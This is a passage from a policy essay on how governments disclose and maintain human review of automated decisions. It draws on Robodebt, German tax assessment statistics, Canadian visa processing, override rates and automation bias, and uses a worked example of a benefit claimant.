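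| | A human influences the case | No human influences the case |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity: an officer checks the payslip, decides and signs | Skeuomorphic humanity: an officer signs whatever the software proposes |
| **No human appears to be involved** | Faux automation: the letter credits "our system", but an official chose the income figure | Full automation: the software refuses the claim overnight and the letter makes that clear |

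A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older version of the same thing, like the shutter click on a phone camera that has no shutter. *Strange Loops* gives a human example, a clerk at a vehicle licensing office. A driver has her insurance card on her phone, but the rules require paper. She pleads with the clerk, who seems open to persuasion but has no authority to make an exception. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call this a bait-and-switch because the human presence calms people without giving them any recourse.

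Unlike the clerk, Ana's reviewer has the power to grant the claim. The reviewer just doesn't look at it, so a phone call might work, whereas pleading with the clerk is hopeless. Both belong in the same box of the table, but Ana would want to know which of them she was dealing with.

Voters also can't object to the automation of benefit refusals if a person's signature on every refusal hides it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues worry that a false sense of familiarity will lead people to accept automation they would otherwise reject, but they don't condemn every human façade. Many people think a person should deliver a grave diagnosis, even if a machine made it. A clerk who explains a refusal she can't change may still do something worthwhile, provided the customer knows she can only explain it.

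Faux automation also occurs in government, though it is less familiar there. In 2018 journalists found widespread errors in US Senate campaign finance records and traced them to human workers who had mislabelled images before a company's software processed them. In benefits offices, officials can influence the result by choosing which figure to enter. If an applicant's letter then reads "Our system has determined that you are not eligible", she will blame the software and may demand that a human look at her case, even though a human caused the problem. She also can't ask who judged her or whether that person was prejudiced.

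Hiding the human role also creates a privacy risk. Users of Expensify, an app for expense claims, were dismayed to learn that contract workers were reading receipts they thought only a machine would see. Someone applying to a government agency might upload a psychiatrist's letter on the same assumption. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues suspect there is almost never a good reason to make a human decision look automated.

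Their table simplifies both questions to yes or no, as they admit. People may know that a human is involved but misjudge what he does, as Canadian visa applicants do. According to *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, a briefing note from the immigration department (IRCC), officers make all final refusals "after thorough review" and no automated system can recommend one. But an immigration lawyer quoted in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary visa application. Another lawyer told Daily Hive that some refusal reasons had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application.

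Neither detail proves that nobody read the files. Two minutes may be plenty for an application with a missing document, and the timestamp is a single example. But applicants have no way to find out. The records they can obtain don't simply state whether automated sorting played a part, one lawyer told New Canadian Media, and applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software sorted them. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study by University of Toronto researchers, compared the department's published assessment of its system with thousands of Reddit posts, where applicants were trying to infer the rules, such as a minimum bank balance, from one another's results.

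### Too many notices, at too high a price

The Commonwealth of Australia paper accepts as a general principle that people should be told about a system's role in their own case. It also warns that agencies could cause "notification fatigue" by sending very large numbers of notices about minor or routine decisions to people who can do little with them.

This is a good reason to be selective. How tired people get of notices depends on how many they receive and whether the notices ever contain anything new. Ana gets a decision letter anyway, so two more sentences in it don't add another message. But people will soon ignore a sentence that is identical in every letter, as they do cookie banners. Agencies could describe the human role in letters that refuse, reduce or cancel something important, and use a public register to describe it for decisions like parking permits. Members of the British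 public who discussed the question at length settled on a similar division. This rule would miss some people, such as a claimant whom the agency awards too much and later pursues for the debt, so anyone should be able to ask about the human role in their case.

Cost is a more serious worry for agencies that make millions of decisions. Software can fill in most of a notice at little cost, but somebody has to record what the officer did. If that takes 30 seconds a case, the agency that refers 30,000 claims a year to reviewers would spend 250 hours on it. That is 2.5% of the 10,000 hours that 20-minute reviews would take, but more than the 167 hours that 20-second reviews would take. Recording is therefore expensive relative to review only if officers hardly review the claims, and an agency in that position could save the money by describing the decisions as automated.

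English judges have not been very sympathetic to complaints about the administrative burden of disclosure. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) discuss a 2010 case in which the Court of Appeal required a London council to explain the mathematical tool it used to set personal care budgets. The court accepted that the burden "would not be insignificant", but held that simple fairness required the explanation. In an earlier case, about a model for judging whether drugs were worth their price, the court was very reluctant to let such burdens prevent disclosure. Both cases concerned how a tool worked, so they support notices about the official's work only by analogy.

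Canada's immigration department, IRCC, announced in *Explaining application refusals* (2025) that it now includes the officer's decision notes with the refusal letter. A very busy agency can evidently attach text about the individual case, but that text may not be informative. Cassandra Fultz, who represents applicants, told New Canadian Media that she routinely sees refusals stating only that the purpose of travel "is not consistent with a temporary stay", without mentioning the evidence.

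### Gaming the rules and exposing officials

Governments often keep their rules secret to stop people from exploiting them. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* gives fraud prevention as a reason for keeping the rules of its tools internal. According to the Australian paper, fraudsters could use a complete set of rules to design a successful claim.

The risk that disclosure will help fraudsters depends on which facts an agency discloses. If it announces that no officer looks at claims under $500, many dishonest claimants will keep their claims just below that amount. But a fraudster who is told that an officer compared his payslip with his payroll record learns little beyond the need to forge both. Agencies can reduce the risk by telling people what happened in their own case, after the decision, without revealing how they choose cases for review. Some risk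 remains, because someone who claims every month could keep track of which claims an officer opened and try to work out how they were chosen.

Officials have reason to worry about being named. A claimant who has just lost her income might look up a named officer and turn up at their house. *Strange Loops* mentions two old customs for hiding which human was responsible: the firing squad in which one rifle holds a blank, and the unsigned judgment that a court issues as a body. The unsigned judgment is the better model for a benefits office, because readers know that judges decided the case and which court is responsible. An agency could likewise describe what "an assessment officer" examined and had the power to change, give a reference number, and keep the officer's name on file for a tribunal.

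Officials might also behave differently if claimants could see what they did. Some would open every payslip without reading it, just so that the log showed they had opened it. That would make the notice less reliable as evidence of a review, though probably still at least as reliable as a signature.

### The words "reviewed by a human"

Adé's letter contains the best argument against disclosing human review. In experiments, even minimal human review made decisions seem fairer, so an agency can gain trust just by adding four words. It might even keep a pointless review going so that it can continue to mention it. On this view, people would be better off if the agency said nothing about human involvement.

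The objection may well be right about vague statements, which readers will take to mean a thorough review. It is much weaker against a notice that states the limits of the review, such as "The officer read a summary of your job duties and did not compare it with your application." Few people would find that reassuring. If an agency doesn't know what its officers did, it should not mention them in the letter.

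### Would an accurate decision and a good appeal be enough?

Fultz told New Canadian Media that if the reasons for a refusal don't engage with the evidence, it hardly matters whether a person or a machine produced them. One could go further and argue that an agency owes people a correct decision and a way to fix an incorrect one, but doesn't have to tell them who or what did each part of the work.

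The legal scholar Aziz Huq gives the most developed defence of this position in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers four grounds on which people might be entitled to have a human decide: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and wider effects on society. He concludes that none of them supports a general right. Human decisions can be worse than automated ones. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and dropped a model that was very good at finding defective water pipes, and the people who then chose where to look found far fewer.

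Huq suggests that people might instead have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common standards of performance. Huq would add standards of due process, privacy and equality that scholars have yet to work out. This is broader than calibration in statistics, which means, for example, that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. He would rather rely on frequent audits to catch errors than on individuals exercising a right, because individuals may be too erratic a safeguard.

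This argument has considerable merit. A program that subtracted tool repayments would help Ana more than any notice would, and it would help every other joiner too. Huq also limits his argument to decisions that suit machines, excluding those that have an ethical component or lack enough historical data. The father of three could therefore still insist that a person consider his family.

But Huq's argument is against requiring a human, and it doesn't justify pretending that one was involved. If the software is more accurate than the officers, the agency can tell Ana so. Huq's position makes it easier to be candid, because the agency need not be embarrassed to say that no officer examined her claim. In the maths prediction experiment, for example, people who could change the recommendations ended up slightly less accurate.

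A good appeal process doesn't replace disclosure either, because people have to decide to use it. If the software is right 99% of the time, it still gets 1,000 out of 100,000 claims wrong. An audit might estimate that number very well without identifying Ana's claim as one of them. Ana has the payslip, so she can check her own case most easily. Huq himself retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. What the first reviewer did would matter much less if every refusal went automatically to an independent person who started afresh, but few agencies could afford that.

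Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, criticises disclosure as too weak. An explanation of one refusal can satisfy a formal duty without revealing biased data or the interests of private suppliers. Responsibility is spread across so many organisations that there may be no one who can meaningfully be held accountable, and the people expected to use their rights are often overwhelmed. Smith wants public monitoring and a say for citizens in how governments adopt these systems.

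Smith is right that Ana can't learn from her letter whether the payroll feed gives the agency misleading data about thousands of other workers, but an advice centre with 50 such letters might be able to. If all 50 mention an unopened payslip, the centre has found a pattern it can take to an ombudsman or a newspaper. Landau and colleagues also recommend that agencies monitor how many decisions people challenge and why, since a high rate may indicate a flaw in the system. Individual notices would supply some of the evidence for public monitoring, though they are a poor substitute for it.

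### Three ways to write Ana's letter

An agency could describe exactly the same refusal in any of these ways:

- **General:** "Automated tools were used in processing your claim."
- **Official:** "An officer made this decision."
- **Specific:** "A computer program took your income of $1,400 from your employer's payroll record and proposed a refusal. An officer checked that figure against the payroll record and approved the refusal. The officer did not open the payslip you uploaded. The officer could have corrected your income or granted your claim. Last year, officers changed 2 in every 100 results they reviewed for this payment."

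| Wording | Is it true? | Is it useful to Ana? | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Yes, under almost any arrangement | Barely | Yes, but it could hardly be false |
| Official | It depends on what "made" means | It shows who is formally responsible, and may put her off appealing | Only that an officer signed |
| Specific | Only if records support each sentence | Yes, above all the figure and the unopened payslip | Yes, against the access log, the software's permissions and the agency's counts |

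The general wording is safe for the agency because it covers everything from fetching a record to deciding the claim. Ana might wonder whether a computer got something wrong, but she wouldn't know what.

The official wording is the riskiest of the three. A lawyer could defend it, since an officer with legal authority signed the refusal, but most readers would wrongly take it to mean that the officer thought about the claim. Nobody could prove the wording false, because no record could settle whether approving the refusal without much thought counts as "making" a decision.

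The specific wording makes small factual claims, each of which can be checked and found false. An investigator could look up whether anyone opened the payslip and test whether the officer's screen allowed a correction. Agencies can describe the division of work this specifically. IRCC (2022) did so when it announced a tool for visitor records, the documents that let people extend a stay in Canada. It explained that the tool could find a routine applicant eligible, and that an officer would then decide whether the person was still admissible and make the final decision. The announcement was about applicants in general, however, and didn't cover what the officer would read.

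The sentence about how often officers change results is the least useful to Ana. A low rate can come from good software or careless reviewing, and she might mistake a rate of 2% for her chance of winning an appeal and give up. The figure would be more useful in a public register, beside the share of appeals that succeed. If officers change 2% of results and 30% of appeals succeed, officers may be missing many errors, although people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

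Specific notices can also save an agency work. Ben, whose payslip lists no repayments, might read, "An officer opened your payslip and found no payments that we can leave out of your income." He would then have good reason not to appeal. With the official wording, he and Ana would get the same letter, so either both would appeal or neither would.

An agency will probably resist the sentence about the unopened payslip more than any other, because it invites an appeal and a court might treat it as evidence that the officer ignored something relevant. The agency could leave the sentence out, but then Ana would not know that the payslip went unopened. It could instead have its officers open the payslips, which takes about a minute each.

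## What records show about human intervention over a system's life

"An officer opened your payslip" could be true of Ana's agency in its first year and false in its fifth. To find out whether this happens, researchers need figures on the same system from at least two dates, which agencies rarely publish. The figures also have to distinguish between officials getting a smaller share of cases and officials doing less with each one. Managers normally have to decide to send officials fewer cases, so there is usually a document or statistic recording the change, but officials can start reading less carefully without anyone deciding that they should.

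### Robodebt

Robodebt, the unlawful Australian scheme for raising welfare debts, is the clearest case of officials disappearing from a process. Centrelink, the federal welfare agency, had long compared the income people declared with the pay their employers reported to the tax office. Information Age dates the automatic comparison from 2001. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, dates the department's investigations of mismatches from 1991. Both accounts agree that officers assessed the mismatches by hand until 2016.

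A mismatch between income records does not necessarily mean that someone owes a debt. Suppose a student claims benefits from July to December, when she earns nothing, then works from January to June and earns $26,000. Australia calculates entitlement fortnight by fortnight, so she owes nothing. But a method called income averaging divides her annual pay by 26, which makes it appear that she earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she truthfully declared zero.

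Under the old process, a compliance officer would have asked her for payslips. If she couldn't supply them, the officer would generally have used legal powers to get fortnightly payroll records from her employer, then typed the figures into a debt calculator. The department acknowledged in its guidelines that averaging could make a debt too high or too low, and allowed it only after the officer had tried "every possible means" of finding her actual income.

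In July 2016 the department launched the Online Compliance Intervention, which the media named Robodebt. People received letters inviting them to confirm their income online. Meers and colleagues describe two changes from the old process. Claimants became almost entirely responsible for collecting and entering the pay records, and if they didn't do it in time, the system used the averaged figure. Officers also no longer had to contact employers. The method of calculating the debt stayed the same, but automation removed the department's search for the facts used in it.

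Documenting past wages was much harder for claimants than reporting last fortnight's. The system went back up to six financial years, and the department had never warned people to keep their payslips that long. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help. Many people had left the benefit system and never received the letter because Centrelink had their old address.

Officers also lost a smaller decision, whether to add a 10% recovery fee. They had been able to add it if satisfied that someone had, for example, refused to provide information without a reasonable excuse. In the original online design, people offered an excuse by ticking a box about "personal factors".

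The number of cases rose at the same time. Officers had been able to investigate about 20,000 mismatches a year, while the new system generated about 20,000 letters a week. The department expected to carry out 783,000 assessments in 2016–17, 39 times the old annual number. The Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission cites 681,292 reviews in the phase that began in early 2017, which would have taken officers about 34 years at the old rate. These "reviews" are cases in the programme, and an officer did not necessarily examine each one.

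These numbers show that the default outcome had changed. Before 2016, a person heard nothing if no officer had time to look into a mismatch, but afterwards, a person who didn't respond ended up with a debt if no officer looked into it. The numbers don't include how many cases officers still handled, so they can't be used to calculate a referral share for the later years.

The department planned to remove its officers from the process and did so in stages. According to a passage of the Royal Commission's report reposted by Self-Employed Australia, the aim was "to reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" on the department's side, and the predicted savings depended on it. Services Australia, the department's successor, lists several phases between a pilot in early 2015 and late 2019, including a manual programme.

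Other checks did little to make up for the officers' absence. In 2017 the Ombudsman's staff were satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had when it made each decision. That condition matters because the officers' main contribution had been to get better information. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later found that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results. Tribunals could have corrected individual debts, but Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023) report in *Automated States* that external review corrected only 0.05% of Robodebt errors.

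The government restored the requirement for evidence first. In November 2019 it announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the financial regulator. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero. It has since accepted, at least in principle, all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations. The November 2019 change protected the student in the example, because her annual total alone could no longer create a debt, but it did not by itself guarantee that an officer would write to her employer.

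Services Australia has more recently tested machine learning on debts. One model identified potential debts where the person was likely to be found to owe nothing, so that staff could review and close those cases first. The agency told Information Age that its models do not determine debts. If staff do examine every case the model ranks, this is very different from Robodebt, though cases ranked last may wait a long time for review.

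### Germany's tax returns

Robodebt removed officers within a couple of years. German tax offices have been doing the same gradually, and they publish the *Autofallquote*, the share of income tax assessments that software completes without an official.

The offices introduced their current risk management system in 2010. It compares each return with other data, such as earlier returns and figures from similar businesses, and looks for signs that the state might lose tax. If it finds none, the software can issue the assessment without any official learning what the return contained. Otherwise it gives an official a list of points to check.

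The tax justice group Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit (2022) gives the national share for 2016 and 2019. The later figures come from the federal government's answer to parliament, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025). The figures for the state of Baden-Württemberg come from Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025).

| Year | Fully automated, all Germany | Fully automated, Baden-Württemberg |
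|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.5% | – |
| 2019 | 10% | – |
| 2022 | 12.9% | 12.61% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 12.88% |
| 2024 | 16.7% | 15.93% |

If the government counted the same way throughout, the share of assessments that reached an official fell from 96.5% to 83.3% in eight years, and no year in the table reverses the trend. The decline seems to have continued in 2025. *Tax Return Processing Delays Rise in Germany, Prompting Calls for Judicial Reform*, from osna.fm, puts the automated share at nearly 23% that year, up from just under 22% in 2024. But its 2024 figure is five points above the government's, so its numbers can't simply be added to the table.

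Officials can handle more cases even as the share referred to them falls. Baden-Württemberg's offices completed about 4.12 million income tax cases in 2022 and 4.69 million in 2024. Applying the state's percentages to those totals gives roughly 3.60 million cases handled by officials in 2022 and 3.94 million in 2024, a 9% rise, although the referral share fell by three points. The average time to complete a case dropped from 62 days to 50 over the same period.

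Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit notes that the more than two million returns automated in 2019 were almost all simple and quick to process. An employee with one job and no unusual deductions probably loses little when no official reads her return, and she may get her refund sooner. Her situation is quite different from that of someone accused of hiding income under Robodebt.

Staffing figures are consistent with the trend in the automated share. According to the federal government's answer, the states' tax administrations had 3,400 IT staff in 2015 and 4,785 in 2024, a rise of 41%. Tax office staff fell slightly, from 97,603 in 2022 to 96,901 in 2024. This resembles the "system-level" bureaucracy that Zouridis and colleagues described, though tax office staff still outnumber IT staff by about 20 to 1.

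### What auditors found in the remaining checks

The German statistic counts a return as handled by a human even if the official looked at only one line. In principle, officials are supposed to check only the points the software flags. If it flags a commuting expense, the official checks that expense and can skip the rest of the return. So 83.3% is an upper limit on the share of returns that someone read in full, and the true share is probably far lower.

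Since 2016, German law has required tax offices to select some returns at random for a comprehensive check by an official, who must look beyond the points the software flagged. These checks are meant to reveal risks that the software misses. In *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), the audit office of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate examined how officials carried them out.

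The auditors found defects in 293 of 488 randomly selected assessments, or 60%. A defect could be an error in applying the law or a failure to establish the facts properly, so a defective assessment did not necessarily produce a wrong tax bill. The net loss of tax was about €175,000. The officials had not checked these returns more widely or deeply than ordinary ones. They took steps to establish the facts in only one case in five, and skipped simple checks, such as the distance from a taxpayer's home to her workplace, even where the claim looked doubtful.

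All 488 cases would count as human reviews in a statistic because an official handled each return, but a good part of the comprehensive check required by law never took place. The auditors add that their colleagues in Bavaria and Berlin had found much the same. Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit cites the Bavarian finding that from 2013 to 2015, officials had not adequately established the facts in 57% of flagged cases on average. The Bavarian auditors also found that the software often flagged points wrongly, which gave officials unnecessary work.

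These audits do not show that checks became less thorough, since nobody measured the same checks at launch and they may never have been thorough. The number of checks did fall in Rhineland-Palatinate. Starting with returns for 2018, the state cut the share it randomly selects for comprehensive checks from 3% to 2%, the level in the other states. Its offices make more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so if the rate applies to all of them, comprehensive checks fell from about 39,000 to 26,000 a year.

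The state tax authority replied that most of the cases dated from before it had trained its staff on the subject. It thought the training was already working, because officials were now changing more of the returns they checked. This is plausible, but the auditors had also found that officials didn't mark their changes, and that in almost 40% of the cases the system did not correctly record what the taxpayer had originally declared. The authority can't reliably count corrections when the corrected figure overwrites the original.

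Auditors sometimes object to too much human work. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) criticised officials for looking at the whole case before assigning taxpayers to risk classes. The auditors said this defeated the purpose of a system meant to limit officials to selective checks. In Bavaria, auditors concluded that the risk-management software still had faults more than ten years after its introduction. They advised improving its data and giving higher priority to the projects for testing it (ORH, *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer*, 2025).

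One audit office did measure the quality of officials' work twice. Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg's *Denkschrift 2012 Beitrag Nr. 20* (2012) compares assessments for the tax years 1996 and 2006, both before the current risk system. The share of employees' assessments to which auditors objected rose from 8.0% to 11.5%, almost entirely because of errors over travel distances. For other income tax cases, the share fell from 23.5% to 16.7%. Officials made many mistakes when they handled nearly every case. Repeating the comparison after 2010 would provide very useful evidence on what happened to human checks once software chose which cases officials checked.

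### Patchier records from Sweden, Canada and the United States

Outside Australia and Germany, figures that cover two dates tend to measure something close to human intervention rather than intervention itself. The Swedish municipality of Trelleborg, often cited as a model or a warning, began automating decisions on social assistance in the second half of the 2010s. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch reported that the municipality had reduced its caseworkers for these benefits from 11 to 3. We can't tell from this what share of applications the remaining three examined, or how often they departed from the software's result. If the software took over data entry and left them to concentrate on difficult families, the people who most needed a caseworker might have got more time with one.

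Canada's immigration department began using software to sort visitor visa applications in 2018, starting with applicants from China and India, and extended the sorting to all other countries in January 2022. The software can find the most routine applicants eligible, so more people now have their eligibility decided without an officer. There seems to be no public data tracking over time how often officers disagree with the sorting or how long they spend on each file. A lawyer drew a figure of under two minutes from internal data, but that is a single measurement.

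Since 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a risk score to help officers decide whether to detain people while their cases proceed. According to data obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union, ICE's New York office released about 47% of people classed as low risk between 2013 and June 2017, and 3% in roughly the next two years.

Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had altered the tool so that it no longer recommended release for anyone. Before the change, an officer who released someone might have been following the tool, but afterwards any release went beyond what it recommended. The sharp fall in releases therefore doesn't show whether officers overrode the tool more or less often than before.

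### Low override rates on a single date

Poland's system for profiling unemployed people is one of two European systems often cited as proof that officials stop overriding software. In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help a job centre could offer them. Clerks could change the profile, and did so in 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170, according to a ministry figure in a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

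Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. The audit organisation Eticas reported in 2022 that officers kept the system's risk level in about 95% of cases.

Both figures show low override rates at a single point in time, so the rates may have been low from the start or may have fallen. The Polish figure fits poorly with a decline, because Panoptykon published it only about a year after the profiling began. If clerks were already changing so few profiles, intervention could hardly fall further. The Spanish system had been running since 2007, so officers had time to become less inclined to disagree with it, but one figure isn't enough to tell whether they did.

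VioGén's 5% override rate is more than eight times Poland's, and because the system assesses tens of thousands of women, it amounts to many changed decisions. Whether 5% is too low depends on how often VioGén's risk assessments are wrong.

Officials may also leave a result alone because the rules give them little choice. Bednarz and Zalnieriute report that the tool Australia uses to sort job seekers leaves caseworkers little scope to override its initial result, whereas caseworkers using similar tools in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia have ultimate control. A low override rate in Australia would therefore partly reflect the rules. Some systems, such as the Australian aged care tool, have an override rate of zero because assessors cannot override the result.

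### Judges who drifted away from the score

In two American states where researchers tracked judges over several years, the judges came to follow risk scores less closely. This suggests that people don't inevitably come to defer to software.

Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Release without money bail became the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, though judges could depart from it. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, found that judges' bail decisions changed markedly when the law took effect, but that the change faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. A study of only the first months would have overstated the law's lasting effect.

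Virginia had adopted a risk score for sentencing some nonviolent offenders about a decade earlier. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

These studies are better evidence about change over time than the Polish and Spanish figures, because they include decisions from before and after judges began receiving scores. But judges are unusual reviewers. They had made these decisions for years without software, they have considerable independence, and they receive the score as advice. A benefits officer with a queue of proposed refusals has less experience of deciding without software, has less independence, and receives a proposed decision instead of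 advice.

A judge who ignores a score is still involved in the decision, but he hasn't necessarily examined the score and found it wrong, so the judges' behaviour shouldn't be counted as a success for human oversight. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, so little may have been lost when judges stopped using them. If a score did predict reoffending well, judges who stopped using it could release dangerous people and keep harmless ones in jail.

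Caseworkers, who have less status than judges, sometimes take back control too. Bednarz and Zalnieriute describe welfare software in Ontario that displaced caseworkers as legal decision-makers. The caseworkers regained much of their discretion by developing complicated workarounds. An override count would probably miss this, since a caseworker who knows which menu option produces the right result doesn't have to override anything.

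### Why an override rate can't be read alone

Suppose an agency reports that its reviewers change 0.9% of the results they see. The rate depends on how often the software is wrong and on how many of its errors the reviewers catch:

override rate = error rate × share of errors caught

This assumes that reviewers never change a correct result. Two very different offices, each with 100,000 reviewed cases, can then report the same rate.

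| | Good software, careful reviewers | Poor software, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the software gets wrong | 1% (1,000) | 5% (5,000) |
| Errors the reviewers catch | 90% (900) | 18% (900) |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Errors that reach the public | 100 | 4,100 |

Somebody in Ana's position would be 41 times as likely to receive an uncorrected wrong decision from the second office as from the first, but she couldn't tell this from the published rate.

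Override rates recorded over several years have the same weakness, because a fall can mean either better software or less careful review. Suppose two offices began with software that was wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers who caught 90% of the errors, so each had an override rate of 4.5%. If developers in one office then fixed most of the faults, while most reviewers in the other stopped reading the cases, both offices could report a fall to 0.9%.

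A high override rate is no more reassuring, because reviewers also make mistakes, as they did in the maths prediction experiment. If reviewers in the office with good software wrongly changed 1% of the correct results, they would add 990 harmful overrides to the 900 useful ones. The override rate would rise to 1.89%, making the reviewers look twice as vigilant even though most of their overrides were harmful.

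The same difficulty applies to the Rhineland-Palatinate tax authority's claim that more frequent changes were a sign of better checking. Officials could have been catching more errors, but it could also be that taxpayers were making more errors or that nervous officials were disallowing deductions they should have accepted.

To tell the two offices apart, somebody has to re-examine cases that the reviewers left unchanged. A fairly small sample is enough when the difference is this large. In a random sample of 500 such cases from each office, an expert would expect to find at most one or two missed errors in the office with careful reviewers and about 21 in the other. The auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate re-examined a similar number, 488 assessments at four tax offices, and learned things about human review that an override rate could not have shown.

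### How general the decline is

The evidence for a falling referral share is fairly good in agencies that process large numbers of similar cases. Germany's series covers the whole country over eight years, and Robodebt removed officers from most of a process by design. The high automated shares in Dutch child benefit and Danish farm subsidies suggest that other agencies have reduced human involvement further, since officials once processed those files themselves. A bulk-processing agency with reliable data is unlikely to send a growing share of simple cases to humans.

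There is much less evidence that reviewers who keep their cases come to examine them less. None of the administrative systems here has published figures over time on how often reviewers changed the software's results or how many of its errors they caught. The German audits found poor checks but did not establish that the checks had once been better, and the Polish clerks overrode almost nothing from early on. Such a decline may well be common, and there are good reasons to expect it, but so far it is mostly inferred from how people behave in experiments and offices. The best studies that followed reviewers for years are about judges, and they found the opposite trend.

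Agencies tend to send a shrinking share of routine cases to officials, and how officials handle the cases they still receive varies with their powers, workload and attachment to their own judgement. This is more defensible than the broader claim that human intervention falls once a system is established, because some reviewers stop checking cases, some never checked them, and a few take decisions back from the software.

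Many agencies may be able to produce better evidence. The German federal government told parliament that tax offices already record each access to an individual taxpayer's case (Deutscher Bundestag, *Sachstand zur Digitalisierung der Steuerverwaltung*, 2020). The offices keep these logs to protect confidentiality, and data protection officers check them for improper access. The same logs might show how many files nobody opened.

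## Why reviewers come to intervene less

If the access logs at Ana's agency showed that reviewers had stopped opening payslips, the reason might be that the system had improved. Reviewers of a new system keep finding the same few faults. Once they report these faults and the developers fix them, reviewers have less to correct.

The logs would look the same if the reviewers had stopped trying, so it helps to know whether opening the payslip was still worth the effort.

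### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if

chance of an error × chance of catching it × harm avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a ten-minute check costs the agency $10 in wages and catches 90% of errors, and a wrong refusal does $2,000 of harm to the claimant. When the software gets 5% of cases wrong, each check prevents $90 of harm on average. If the developers cut the error rate to 0.2%, the same check prevents $3.60 of harm, less than the $10 it costs. The check breaks even at an error rate of about 0.56%.

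Even at 0.2%, the agency should keep checking. A one-minute look at the payslip costs $1, and if it catches half of the errors, it prevents $2 of harm. The ten-minute check also remains worthwhile for people who would suffer more from a mistake. If a wrong refusal would make a family lose its home, a harm of perhaps $50,000, the check again prevents $90. As software improves, reviewers can reasonably shorten most of their checks and keep the long ones for the people a mistake would harm most.

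An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives some idea of how much a short check can find. An AI model reviewed draft financial figures containing planted errors, and could look up a limited number of lines in the companies' accounts. It caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine, so the first lookup found far more than a typical later one. Human reviewers, however, may use their first minute less well than the model used its first lookup.

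Agencies can also choose cases for review in which an error is likely. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, with AI flagging suspicious cases for a person to review before payment. The simulation assumes that 80% of the flags point to real errors and that reviewers correct 80% of those, which gives 64 corrections per 100 flagged cases. At an error rate of 0.2%, a reviewer who caught 90% of errors would have to read about 35,600 unselected files to make 64 corrections. The flags would miss errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

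### One error every twelve and a half days

As the software improves, a reviewer sees fewer of the errors that remind her why she checks payslips. Suppose she reads 40 files a day. With an error rate of 5%, she sees two errors a day on average. At 0.2%, she sees one every 12.5 working days on average, and about one reviewer in seven would see none in five weeks.

She also risks little by not checking the payslips. If she skips them for a whole day, there is a 92% chance that she misses no errors, compared with 13% under the old software. If she does miss one, she probably won't find out, because the claimant may not appeal, and a different office may handle any appeal. She gradually comes to believe that payslips don't matter, because checking them makes no difference in 499 files out of 500.

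People seem to get worse at finding things that are rarely there. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for an object. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Searching images is not much like reading benefit claims, so the size of the effect may be different for reviewers, but the direction is probably the same.

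A large agency that makes a million decisions with an error rate of 0.2% still makes 2,000 errors. The old software would have made 50,000, and reviewers who caught 90% of them would have let 5,000 through. So even if every reviewer stopped checking when the better software arrived, fewer people would receive wrong decisions than before, which counts in favour of checking somewhat less.

Reviewers working to the old standard of ten minutes a file would catch 1,800 of the remaining 2,000 errors. Checking a million files this way would cost $10 million, or about $5,600 for each error corrected, which is more than the $2,000 of harm each error causes. One-minute checks would correct 1,000 errors at $1,000 each.

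Reviewers also change some correct results to incorrect ones. When nearly every file is correct, wrongly changing one in 200 would add more errors than even the ten-minute checks removed.

### Too much trust and too little

Researchers divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into omission errors and commission errors. A reviewer makes an omission error by, for example, never looking for the $300 because nothing on the screen flags it, and a commission error by seeing "$300, tools" on the payslip and approving the refusal anyway. A related problem is complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system properly because it has worked well so far.

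*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) defines automation bias as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability justifies, so someone who accepts nearly everything from very accurate software is not necessarily biased. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence for following it.

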